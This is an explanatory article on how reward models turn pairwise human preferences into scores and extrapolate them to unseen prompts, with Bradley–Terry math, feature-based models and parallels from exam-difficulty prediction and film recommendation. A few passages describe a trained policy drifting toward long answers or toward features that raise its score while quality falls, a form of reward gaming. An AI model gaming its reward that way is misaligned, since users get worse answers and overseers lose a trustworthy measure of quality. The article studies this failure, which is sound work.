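# How reward models extrapolate pairwise preferences to prompts never compared

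## What a reward model learns from comparisons and where it must extrapolate

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. The prompt is what a person types, usually a question or an instruction. A higher score should mean that the people whose judgements were used to train the reward model would consider the response better.

Developers train reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and because people are poor at scoring answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. The training data therefore consist of comparisons, each a judgement that one of two responses, normally to the same prompt, is better. The standard terms, used in *RewardBench 2*, a paper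 on testing reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), are "chosen" for the better response and "rejected" for the other. The rater can also be a language model, as in large collections described in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, all on cooking. One prompt asks how to reheat cooked chicken. Response A is a full paragraph that explains how to heat the meat through and warns the reader to throw it away if it sat out overnight. Response B is one line about microwaving it for two minutes. The rater picks A. After the company opens its assistant to the public, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The reward model trained on these comparisons will score every response to that question too, but the scores may not be reliable.

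### What the scores are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. The loop often runs for thousands or millions of batches, and at each step the reward model scores text that the policy has just written.

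In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to one prompt, scores them and shows the user the top one, without changing any weights. Data filtering, also called rejection sampling, starts the same way, but developers then fine-tune a language model on the top-scoring responses. Lambert says successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

All of these uses score responses that no rater has seen, and all of them select for high scores. If a reward model overrates one response in thirty, a system that picks the highest-scoring of thirty responses will tend to pick the overrated one. An error that would barely change the average score can therefore determine which response the user reads.

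### From a comparison to a score

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated it again in 1952, a history that Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, recount briefly. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The difference between two scores for the same prompt is the margin:

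m = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The model assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring A equal this margin. In terms of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 3 gives 95%, so each extra point raises the probability by less than the one before.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the result. A raw score of 4.2 therefore means little on its own, and scores for different prompts don't share a common zero.

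Training runs the formula backwards. The outcomes are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure looks for scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, with m now standing for the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−m))

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the rater's choice one point above the other response, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the rater's choice. That force is 0.73 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by one point, 0.27 when it ranks the pair correctly by one point, and only 0.05 when it ranks the pair correctly by three. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence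 on training. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two scores in place of the usual predictor.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people. It assumes that every response has one true score, that each rater perceives that score plus a personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. (Using a normal distribution instead gives the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve.) The premise of one true score per response matters much more here than the exact curve, because that premise fails on some prompts.

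### Why almost every use is extrapolation

Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the same formula. In a chatbot arena, people vote between answers from different language models, and each model is a player with its own score. One arena had 130 players and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per player. In reward modelling, each response is a player, and a rater typically compares it only once. N responses therefore come with N/2 comparisons, but a consistent estimate of N separate scores needs at least on the order of N log N. The cooking company has 200,000 responses and 100,000 comparisons, and it will never compare most of those responses again.

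Adding more raters would not make it workable to fit a separate score to each response. Han and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that unique, finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. A pair that is never compared with other responses cannot meet this condition. If A beat B once and neither appears again, the loss keeps falling as the margin between their scores grows, so the best-fitting margin is infinite. The comparison also contains no information about a third response, C.

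Some projects collect more comparisons per prompt. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Ford's condition still fails because the top response in a strict ranking never loses. And no comparison connects the responses on chicken to those on rice.

A reward model extends what it learns from comparisons to prompts that were never compared because it scores all responses with the same function. In the default design that Lambert describes, a language model processes the prompt and response together, and a small linear layer turns its final internal state, a long list of numbers called features, into a single score. The same weights produce every score, so training on the comparison about chicken also changes the scores of responses about rice, ibuprofen and contract law. Statisticians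 would call this regression on features.

Many functions can fit the same comparisons. For example, one crude rule might give a point for each safety warning in a response, and another might give a point for every hundred words. If response A on the chicken has one more warning than B and is a hundred words longer, both rules produce a margin of 1, a 73% probability that A is preferred, and a loss of 0.31. If each extra warning comes with a hundred more words throughout the cooking data, the two rules will fit equally well no matter how many such comparisons are collected.

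The two rules disagree about a pair of responses on ibuprofen. One response is short and carries two warnings (the drug can raise blood pressure, and the reader should check with a pharmacist). The other is two hundred words longer and has no warnings. The first rule gives the short response an 88% probability of being preferred, and the second gives it 12%.

Real reward models mix thousands of such rules, but the ambiguity is the same. Zhao discusses a medical prompt on which the rater chose the more cautious answer over a shorter one that left out a critical caveat. The choice does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, and the scores the model infers are "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". In practice, the extrapolation depends on features the language model learned in earlier training. It has a fair chance of being right if those features place a warning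 about old chicken close to a warning about mixing medicines, but a poor chance if the most prominent thing the two chosen responses have in common is their length.

### Four kinds of new case

"New" covers situations that call for quite different remedies. With comparisons on cooking alone, they look like this:

| Kind of case | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New response to a compared prompt | A third answer to the chicken question | The response |
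| New prompt of a familiar kind | How long does cooked rice keep? | The prompt and its responses |
| New domain or language | The ibuprofen question, or the chicken question in Portuguese | The subject or the wording, and the features with it |
| Changed standard of quality | A question on which people want something different from an answer | The preference itself |

The table only partly ranks the cases from easy to hard. A new response to the chicken question is the mildest case if it comes from the same source as the compared responses. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy, so its responses stop meeting that condition. Zhao again uses length as the example. Raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out important qualifications, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then drifts towards answers far longer than any that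 a rater judged. Such a response may be further from the data than an ordinary answer about rice would be, even though its prompt appeared in the comparisons.

A reward model would likely do well on the rice question. The responses probably differ in much the same ways as the responses on chicken did, such as in the storage time and temperature they give and whether they warn about leaving food out. The model's performance depends more on whether the training comparisons covered those differences than on whether any of them were about rice.

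That assurance does not carry over to a new domain. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to judgements stays the same, and Zhao gives a short proof of how bad this can be. Suppose two populations of raters agree on every cooking question and disagree on every question about medicines. Their cooking comparisons are indistinguishable, so any training procedure that sees only cooking must produce the same reward model for both, and on medicines that model must fail at least one of them. The proof allows for any pattern of disagreement, whereas most real people who like clear, accurate cooking advice also like clear, accurate medical advice. But that regularity is an assumption about people, and the cooking data cannot confirm it. The straightforward remedy is to collect comparisons on medicines and either train on them from the start or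 use them to fine-tune the existing model, a step that *GRAM* (2025), a proposal for a general-purpose reward model, lists among the standard applications.

A changed standard, which Zhao calls concept shift, is a different sort of problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives reasons to expect it. What people count as a good answer varies with the task, their expertise, their culture and what is at stake, so the same person may want directness in one setting and caution in another. For example, someone with a hot pan wants one confident instruction, but may want to hear about the doubts when asking about ibuprofen. Another million comparisons on cooking would measure the cooking standard more precisely but bring the model no closer to the medical one. They might even do harm by making the model more confident in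 scores based on the wrong standard.

Comparisons that raters make under the new standard can help if the input shows which standard applies, but often it doesn't. A nurse and a worried patient can type the ibuprofen question in identical words and want different answers, and a model given only the words has to give each response the same score for both of them. Gârbacea imagines a pool of raters in which 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 in favour of directness. That margin summarizes the pool accurately, but a system that shows users the higher-scoring response will show the direct one every time, even to the 40% who prefer caveats.

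The ibuprofen question may only be a new domain, where people judge answers by the same qualities they look for in a recipe, or the standard may have changed because people weigh those qualities differently in medical answers. We can't tell which from cooking comparisons, so people have to be asked to compare medical answers.

### The order of the work

Anyone building a reward model for prompts like that one starts with the features, since they determine what can carry over from one prompt to another. The next step is to check coverage, which is how far the differences that matter on the new prompts also vary in the training comparisons. Checking this before buying many judgements shows which ones to buy. The builder then collects the comparisons, picks a type of reward model and trains it.

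The builder then looks for shortcuts, rules such as "longer is better" that predict preferences on the compared prompts but fail on others. Next, the builder uses prompts kept out of training to measure pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. After that, the builder estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data, so that a system can hold back or call for a human rater on prompts where the score is close to a guess. Comparing scores across prompts comes last, and only for those who need it, because comparisons within a prompt don't determine that prompt's zero point. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished model can't control the early steps, but should still start by asking which prompts and responses the raters compared.

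## Scoring responses by their features: paired-comparison models with covariates

A reward model can score a response nobody has judged because it computes the score from the response's features, an idea older than language models. In 1973, two decades after Bradley and Terry's paper, A. Springall published a version of their model in which an item's score is a weighted sum of measurements of that item. Statisticians call these measurements covariates, and in a reward model they are the features. Sun and colleagues trace modern reward models back to Springall's model.

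### From one score per response to one weight per feature

The classical Bradley–Terry model is already a logistic regression. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of chatbot rankings, describes its inputs, one for each player. For a match between players i and j, input i is +1, input j is −1 and all the others are 0. The coefficients are the players' scores, so the sum of the inputs weighted by their coefficients is the margin, score i minus score j.

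The chatbot arena has 1.7 million votes, far more than its 130 players require, since N log N is only about 630 if we ignore the constant in front. Sun and colleagues explain N log N by analogy to sorting. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs about that many comparisons on average to sort N items, even when every comparison is correct. The best methods they know of for noisy comparisons need more, on the order of N log³ N.

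The cooking company has 200,000 responses, so N log N is about 2.4 million, or 24 times the number of comparisons it bought. Buying the rest wouldn't help it score a new response about ibuprofen, because each new response adds an input to the regression that is 0 in every past comparison. Any coefficient on that input fits the data equally well.

Springall's change was to compute the score from d features, f₁ to f_d, each with its own weight:

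r(x, A) = w₁f₁(x, A) + w₂f₂(x, A) + … + w_d f_d(x, A)

Subtracting the score of response B gives the margin:

m = w₁[f₁(x, A) − f₁(x, B)] + … + w_d[f_d(x, A) − f_d(x, B)]

This is again logistic regression, but the inputs are differences between the two responses' features instead of +1 and −1. The unknowns are d weights instead of N scores. Every comparison between responses of different lengths helps estimate the weight on length, whatever the prompt. After training, we can score a new response by measuring its features and applying the weights.

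The two crude rules from the cooking data fitted equally well because warnings and length always rose together. Suppose the company now buys comparisons that separate them. In pairs that differ by one warning and nothing else, raters choose the response with the warning 73% of the time. In pairs that differ only by a hundred words, they choose the longer one 62% of the time. The fitted weights are the log-odds of those choices:

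- weight per warning: log(0.73/0.27), or about 1
- weight per hundred words: log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5

With these weights, the short response about ibuprofen, which has two more warnings than the long one and is two hundred words shorter, has a margin of 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. The two crude rules had given it 88% and 12%. The new prediction is right only if warnings and length have the same weights in a medical answer as in a recipe.

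Sports analysts had the same need before reward models existed. Sun and colleagues note that analysts rate a team that has yet to play using its line-up or funding. With text, nobody has to choose the features by hand, but it is hard to list what they measure.

### What cancels within a prompt

Because only differences enter the margin, any feature that has the same value for both responses drops out. Every feature of the prompt alone is like this. Suppose the company adds two features to its model, one that marks medical prompts and one that counts warnings only when the prompt is medical:

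| Feature | Weight | Short response, two warnings | Long response, no warnings | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Hundreds of words | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt is medical | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warnings, if prompt is medical | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | +1.6 |

The scores are 7.1 and 4.5, so the margin is 2.6 and the probability is 93%. If we change the weight of 3 to 300, both scores rise by 297 and the margin stays at 2.6. So we can't use same-prompt comparisons to tell whether that weight should be 3 or 300, however many we collect.

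The last feature is an interaction, which lets the prompt change how much a quality of the response is worth. A prompt can affect which of its responses wins only through interactions. A company with comparisons on cooking alone can't estimate the weight of 0.8, because this feature is 0 for every response it has. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights will set the weight to 0, which brings the prediction back to 73%. If people find warnings tiresome in medical answers and the true weight is −0.8, the short response should have had a 35% chance.

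In a reward model built on a language model, nobody writes out these interactions by hand. The final layer is linear, so any interaction between prompt and response must already be in the hidden state it receives, which the language model computes from both together. If a builder instead embeds the prompt and response separately, concatenates the embeddings and adds a linear layer, the model can't represent interactions. The prompt contributes the same amount to both responses' scores, so its contribution cancels in the comparison, and the model gives each response feature the same weight on every prompt.

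*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) takes the interaction as far as it can go. The players are the language models in a chatbot arena, with the same +1 and −1 inputs as before, but their coefficients θ now depend on the prompt z:

P(i beats j on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θᵢ(z) − θⱼ(z)]))

A language model reads the prompt and outputs one coefficient for each competitor, so each prompt gets its own leaderboard. If one chatbot has a margin of +1 over another on cooking questions and −1 on legal ones, and half the votes come from each, an ordinary leaderboard shows a tie, which is off by one point on every question. The prompt-dependent leaderboard can give the first chatbot a 73% chance of winning on cooking questions and a 27% chance on legal ones. Because the model works from the prompt's text, it can also produce a leaderboard for a prompt that nobody has voted on.

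The method cannot do the same for a new chatbot. It identifies each competitor by name rather than by what it writes, so a chatbot without votes has no coefficient. A reward model can score text from any source, but it must base the score on the text alone.

The circumstances of a comparison can affect its outcome independently of the responses' features. Raters may favour whichever answer they read first, much as a football team does better at home. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds a term for such circumstances to the margin, and its sign flips when the two items swap places. If the term for being read first is 0.2, the first of two equally good responses wins 55% of the time.

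Leaving the term out can badly distort the scores. Yan simulated matches in which the advantage always went to the same side of each pair. The error in a plain Bradley–Terry model's scores rose rapidly as the advantage grew, and adding more players didn't reduce it. With the term included, the error hardly changed. A company that always shows the answer from its newest language model first has the same problem. It would do better to shuffle the order and record it, fit the term in training, and drop the term when it scores responses.

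### A convergence theorem for neural networks

In a weighted sum, the fifth warning in a response adds as much to the score as the first. Statisticians relaxed this assumption long ago. For example, a 1993 model by De Soete and Winsberg lets a feature's contribution follow a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Reward models get the same flexibility from a neural network, and Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can recover the true margins.

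In this setting, a fixed procedure turns each prompt and response into d features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss then turns the features into a score. As the number of comparisons n grows, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones. The predicted differences in score therefore approach the true differences, though the scores can still be off by a constant.

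Logarithmic factors aside, the bound on the error shrinks like

n^(−k/(k + d)), where k = (1 + α)β

Here β describes how smooth the true reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how rare comparisons with near-certain outcomes are. If β = 2 and α = 1, then k = 4. With four features, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. With 2,000 features, a realistic number for a language model, the exponent is 4/2,004, and halving the bound would take about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many comparisons.

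Reward models clearly do better than this bound. It has to hold for every smooth function of 2,000 features, including functions unlike any human preference, and real preferences probably depend on far fewer directions in that feature space. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the method estimates the right quantity, but a company can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

Its assumptions are more useful to a builder than its rate:

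- **The features are fixed and sufficient.** Two responses with identical features must have identical true scores. Developers who fine-tune the whole language model are outside the theorem, since their features change during training.
- **The reward is smooth.** A small change in the features may not cause a jump in the true score.
- **Lopsided comparisons are rare.** Mistaking a probability of 50% for 51% moves the margin by 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% moves it by 0.7. Pairs of similar quality therefore pin down margins much better.
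- **Training gets close to the best possible fit.**
- **New comparisons come from the same source as the old ones.** The theorem bounds an average error over comparisons like those in training. If medical responses lie in a part of the feature space that cooking responses rarely reach, the network can be badly wrong there without disturbing the average.

The theorem doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, which matters for how one collects comparisons. The experiments in the same paper stay within the last assumption. For each of two datasets, Sun and colleagues trained on responses to about 42,000 prompts and tested on about 2,300 others from the same dataset, using an existing reward model in place of the raters. The experiments therefore test the networks on new prompts of a familiar kind, like the question about cooked rice, and don't show how they would do in a new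 domain.

### The part of the score that features miss

Of these assumptions, sufficient features is the most likely to fail on real text. Suppose two answers to the chicken question have the same length and the same warnings, but one gives the cooking temperature as 74°C and the other mistakenly gives it as 47°C. If the features don't capture the temperature, the reward model must give both answers the same score.

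Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, keep Springall's weighted sum and add back a separate term for each item:

score of item i = αᵢ + w₁fᵢ₁ + … + w_d fᵢ_d

The term αᵢ (unrelated to the α in the theorem) is the residual, the part of the item's true score that its features do not predict. The model reduces to the classical model if all the weights are 0, and to Springall's if all the residuals are 0.

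As it stands, the formula has too many unknowns. Adding 1 to the weight on length and subtracting each response's length from its residual leaves every score unchanged. Yan reaches the same conclusion through matrix algebra. Fan and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the residuals to add up to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature, as in ordinary regression. The weights then reflect everything the features can explain, including some things the features don't cause. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, and no feature measures accuracy, the weight on length will include part of the value of accuracy.

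Features make predictions much more accurate when the model is right. Fan and colleagues simulated 200 items with five features each, fitted the model, gave the same items new feature values and predicted the result of every pairing. With 50 comparisons of each pair, the typical error in a predicted probability works out at 0.7 percentage points, against 7.4 for a classical model that ignores features. With an average of 1.4 comparisons per pair, the errors were 4.3 points for the model with features and 8.6 for the classical model.

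The simulated data came from the same model they were fitting, so this is close to a best case. Fan and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true scores were not a weighted sum of the features. In the version furthest from a weighted sum, the model with features still beat the classical one, but its error fell only from 6.5 points at 1.4 comparisons per pair to 5 points at 50. Thirty-six times the data helped very little because the remaining error came from the weighted-sum formula itself.

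Fan and colleagues then tested their model on real records of 50,000 battles between 800 Pokémon, which are video-game creatures. Some Pokémon have a "mega evolved" form with different strengths. The researchers held 28 of these forms out of training and predicted their battles from three features (attack, durability and whether the form is mega evolved) plus the residual of the creature's ordinary form, which they set to zero if it was too small to distinguish from noise. The total logistic loss was 752, compared with 875 for a classical model that gave each held-out form the score of its ordinary one.

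An improvement of 14% from three features is respectable, but the test was easier than a reward model's task. Every new form had a close relative with a battle record and inherited that relative's residual, whereas a reward model scoring a new answer about ibuprofen has no such residual to use.

The cooking company also could not estimate residuals for the responses it already has. The guarantees in the 2022 paper require each item to be compared with on the order of (d + 1) log n others, where n is now the number of items. For 200,000 responses and two features, that is about 37 others each, ignoring constants, but each of the company's responses has been compared with only one.

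*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) reduces the number of residuals to estimate by assuming that most are exactly zero. A penalty on the residuals' absolute size pushes small ones to zero during fitting. The paper also provides a test of whether the features fully explain the differences in scores, which a builder with enough repeated comparisons could run on a reward model's features. On the Pokémon data, the test statistic was between 9.3 and 11.0, depending on the penalty, which exceeded the 4.7 threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that the features were sufficient. At an intermediate penalty, 86 of 757 Pokémon had nonzero residuals.

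The same paper gives confidence intervals for future scores and ranks, and shows how much they narrow when a residual is assumed to be zero. The intervals were computed in two ways for 100 simulated items, five of which had residuals. The first method allowed for uncertainty about every residual. The second decided which residuals were zero, then refitted the model as if that decision were certain. For three items that truly had no residual, the rank intervals spanned 24 to 39 places on average with the first method and 4 to 6 with the second.

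The less conservative intervals for ranks still contained the true ranks in every run. For these items, the less conservative 95% intervals for score differences contained the true difference only 88% or 89% of the time, while the conservative ones contained it at least 95% of the time. An ordinary reward model goes further than the less conservative method, since it treats every residual as zero without checking any of them.

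### What an unknown residual does to a new response

The intervals just described are for items that have already been compared and whose features have since changed. For a response that nobody has compared, there are no data on the residual, so a builder can know only how large residuals tend to be.

That is enough for a useful calculation. Suppose residuals follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, independently for each response, and suppose the weights are exactly right. The true margin is the predicted margin m plus the difference between two residuals, and that difference has standard deviation s√2. The chance that the response with the higher predicted score is truly the better one is

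P(order is right) = Φ(m / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With m = 1 and s = 0.5 this is Φ(1.41), or 92%. With s = 1 it is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

| Predicted margin | Preference probability the model reports | Order right if s = 0.5 | Order right if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 76% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 92% |

Unlike the last two columns, the second gives the chance that one rater, who may be careless or have unusual tastes, picks the response with the higher score. If the model had no residuals, the order would be right 100% of the time in every row, and the 73% would reflect only disagreement among raters.

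A standard reward model has no residual term, so it can't represent the uncertainty in the last two columns. Its predicted margin is 1 whether s is 0.1 or 2. Comparing its probabilities with raters' choices doesn't reveal the problem clearly. Across many pairs with a predicted margin of 1, raters agree with the model 71% of the time if s = 0.5 and about 67% of the time if s = 1, close to the model's 73%. Training makes the gap even harder to see, because it shrinks the weights until the average probabilities fit. Yet with s = 1, the model ranks about a quarter of the pairs with a predicted margin of 1 in the wrong order.

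To estimate s, a builder can pick a few prompts, generate several dozen responses to each, have raters compare every response with many of the others, and fit the model with residuals to the results. This takes many comparisons per response, but it only has to be done on a sample. If s is large, better features will reduce it, whereas more comparisons of the usual kind will only make the estimates of the weights more precise. For example, a feature that records the temperature in the chicken answers moves the difference between 74°C and 47°C out of the residual and into the part of the score that the model can predict.

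The calculation also assumes that residuals average zero among the responses being scored. This is reasonable for responses from the same source as the training data, but doubtful once a policy has drifted towards features that raise the score, because its responses can then get worse in ways that no feature measures.

Educational testers meet the same unknown when they write a new exam question, and recommender systems meet it with every new film.

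## Predicting untried items in testing and recommendation

Like a reward model, an exam board can use features to predict how hard a new question will be, and a film service can use them to predict who will like a new film. Both can check their predictions once students answer the question and viewers rate the film. Their records show how far such predictions can be trusted before any answers or ratings arrive, and how quickly that data should replace them.

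### A question's difficulty as a sum of its features

Exam boards use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and questions' difficulties from the same set of answers. (An "item" is a question.) Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It gives each person p an ability θ_p and each question i a difficulty β_i:

P(p answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_p − β_i)))

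This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of the two items being compared. It too depends only on differences, so testers have to link the scales of two tests before comparing results.

*On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) credits Birnbaum (1968) with the two-parameter model, which adds a discrimination a_i for each question:

P(p answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_p − β_i)))

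A one-point advantage gives a 73% chance of a correct answer if a_i is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5. A standard reward model has no such parameter, so a margin of 1 predicts the same level of agreement among raters on every prompt.

Difficulty estimates become very precise once enough people have answered a question. In the student records used in *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the median question has 2,155 answers, and the average standard error of a difficulty estimate is 0.061. Neither formula gives an estimate for a question that no one has answered.

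Gerhard Fischer addressed this in 1973, the year of Springall's paper on paired comparisons, and in the same way. His linear logistic test model computes the difficulty from Q features of the question, each with a weight:

β_i = w₁X_i1 + w₂X_i2 + … + w_Q X_iQ

De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, fits this model to a questionnaire on verbal aggression that 316 psychology students completed. Each of its 24 items describes a frustrating situation and a reaction, such as "I would curse" or "I would want to shout". "Difficulty" here means how hard it is to agree with the item. The fitted weights work out as follows:

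- starting value: 0.32
- the item is about doing something, not just wanting to: +0.68
- someone else is to blame: −1.03
- the reaction is cursing: −1.03; scolding: +0.03; shouting: +1.00

A shop closing just as you reach the door is classed as your own fault in the questionnaire. For this situation, "I would curse" has a difficulty of 0.32 + 0.68 − 1.03 = −0.03, so a student of average aggressiveness has a 51% chance of agreeing. "I would shout" has a difficulty of 2.00, which gives a 12% chance. The same sum can also predict responses to a situation that nobody has been asked about, such as leaving an umbrella on a train.

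### Why the model needed an error term

Fischer's formula gives two items with the same features exactly the same difficulty. The questionnaire has two items for each of its 12 combinations of features, and people don't react identically to a bus that drives past and a clerk who gives them the wrong train time. Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004), in *Models with item and item group predictors*, therefore add an error term to the prediction of difficulty:

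β_i = w₁X_i1 + … + w_Q X_iQ + ε_i

The term ε_i corresponds to the residual in a paired-comparison model. It is normally distributed, and its variance measures how much the features leave unexplained. In the aggression data, the variance of the difficulties is 1.28 without features and 0.16 with them, so the features explain 87.5% of the variance.

Adding the error term hardly changed the weights but more than doubled their standard errors. The standard error for doing versus wanting, for example, rose from 0.06 to 0.15. The plain model treats all 316 × 24 = 7,584 answers as evidence about the weights. But if an item is unusually easy for a reason that no feature measures, that reason affects all 316 students' answers, and the plain model counts it 316 times. Having only 24 items limits how precisely we can know the weights.

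A company would have this problem if it had a thousand raters judge the same fifty pairs of responses. It would know almost exactly how people feel about those pairs, but its estimate of how much people value safety warnings in general would still be based on fifty examples, however small a standard error its software reported.

### How well text predicts difficulty

The 87.5% is higher than we should expect elsewhere, because psychologists wrote the questionnaire to vary those features and little else. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites a 1991 study that got about 65% for the reading section of a US teachers' exam, using the questions' syntax, content and mental demands.

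Predictions from the raw text of exam questions have done much worse. *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology in education. The organisers released 667 retired multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, 466 for training and 201 for testing. Each had answers from roughly 300 or more medical students. Seventeen teams submitted predictions, which were scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

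Always guessing the average difficulty scored 0.311. The winning system, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.299, which reduces the squared error by only 8%. When the teams predicted how long students would spend on each question, the best system reduced the squared error by 43%, so the text was much more useful for predicting time spent than difficulty. A larger training set may not improve the difficulty predictions much, since an earlier study of the same exam had 12,038 questions and reduced the squared error by 10%.

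General-purpose language models can be asked how hard a question is without the training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models this way in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four sets of exam questions with difficulties from real students. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in the students' order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The models averaged 0.41 on school mathematics but only 0.13 on the 667 medical questions. They also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the students.

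Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, got similar results from ten models on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The best rank correlation was 0.37. All ten models underestimated the questions' difficulty, most of them by about one point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects their average but can't improve their order. Always guessing the average difficulty gave an RMSE of 1.19, lower than that of any model's raw ratings. The model with the lowest RMSE, 1.40, had a rank correlation of only 0.10, because it gave most questions a middling rating.

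More capable models can be worse at judging how difficult a question is. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, labelled easy, medium or hard, and tested on 217 of them. Its measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises calling a hard question easy four times as much as calling it medium.

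| Method | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ConvBERT, a small language model trained on labelled questions | 0.625 |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 0.578 |
| Support vector machine using linguistic features of the text | 0.549 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 0.197 |

GPT-5.4 called 57% of the hard questions easy and recognised fewer than 5% of them as hard. On a slightly different set of questions, GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.43 when the prompt told it to respond as a weak student. This suggests that these models misjudge difficulty partly because they underrate obstacles they don't face themselves. The exact values are uncertain, since GPT-4.1's score fell to 0.447 when its sampling was more random, but the gap between the small trained model and GPT-5.4 is too large to be noise.

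Difficulty depends on the students as well as the question, just as a reward depends on the raters as well as the response. A more capable language model may represent a text in more detail without better predicting how a particular group of people will react to it. Data from those people can make up for that, as they did for ConvBERT. Reward models have an easier task in one respect, because they compare two answers to the same question and don't have to estimate whether a question about kidneys is harder than one about hearts.

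### Films that nobody has rated

Film services have traditionally relied on collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. In a common version, each user and each film has a short list of numbers called factors. Multiplying the matching factors and adding the products predicts how far the user's rating will be from average. Suppose there are two factors, which happen to track action and romance. For a user with factors (1, −0.5) and a film with factors (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the predicted rating is 0.7 stars above average.

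The method learns a film's factors from its ratings, so it can't learn the factors of a film nobody has rated, just as the classical Bradley–Terry model can't score a response nobody has compared. A fitting procedure that penalises large factors sets the unrated film's factors to zero, so its predicted rating is the same whether the user loves horror or hates it. Recommendation researchers call this the cold-start problem.

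Seung-Taek Park and Wei Chu proposed a solution in *Pairwise Preference Regression for Cold-start Recommendation* (2009) that looks a lot like a reward model. They describe each user by features x (such as age and occupation) and each film by features z (such as genre), and give every combination of a user feature and a film feature its own weight:

s(u, i) = sum over all a and b of W_ab · x_ua · z_ib

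One weight might cover students and horror films, for example. The weights don't refer to any individual film, so the formula can score one that arrived this morning. Park and Chu fit the weights to differences between two ratings by the same user:

loss = [(rating of i − rating of j) − (s(u, i) − s(u, j))]²

Some people give every film four stars, while others give only two. That habit cancels in the difference between one user's ratings of two films, just as a prompt offset cancels in a same-prompt comparison. The user corresponds to the prompt and the film to the response. Every weight in W is an interaction between user and film.

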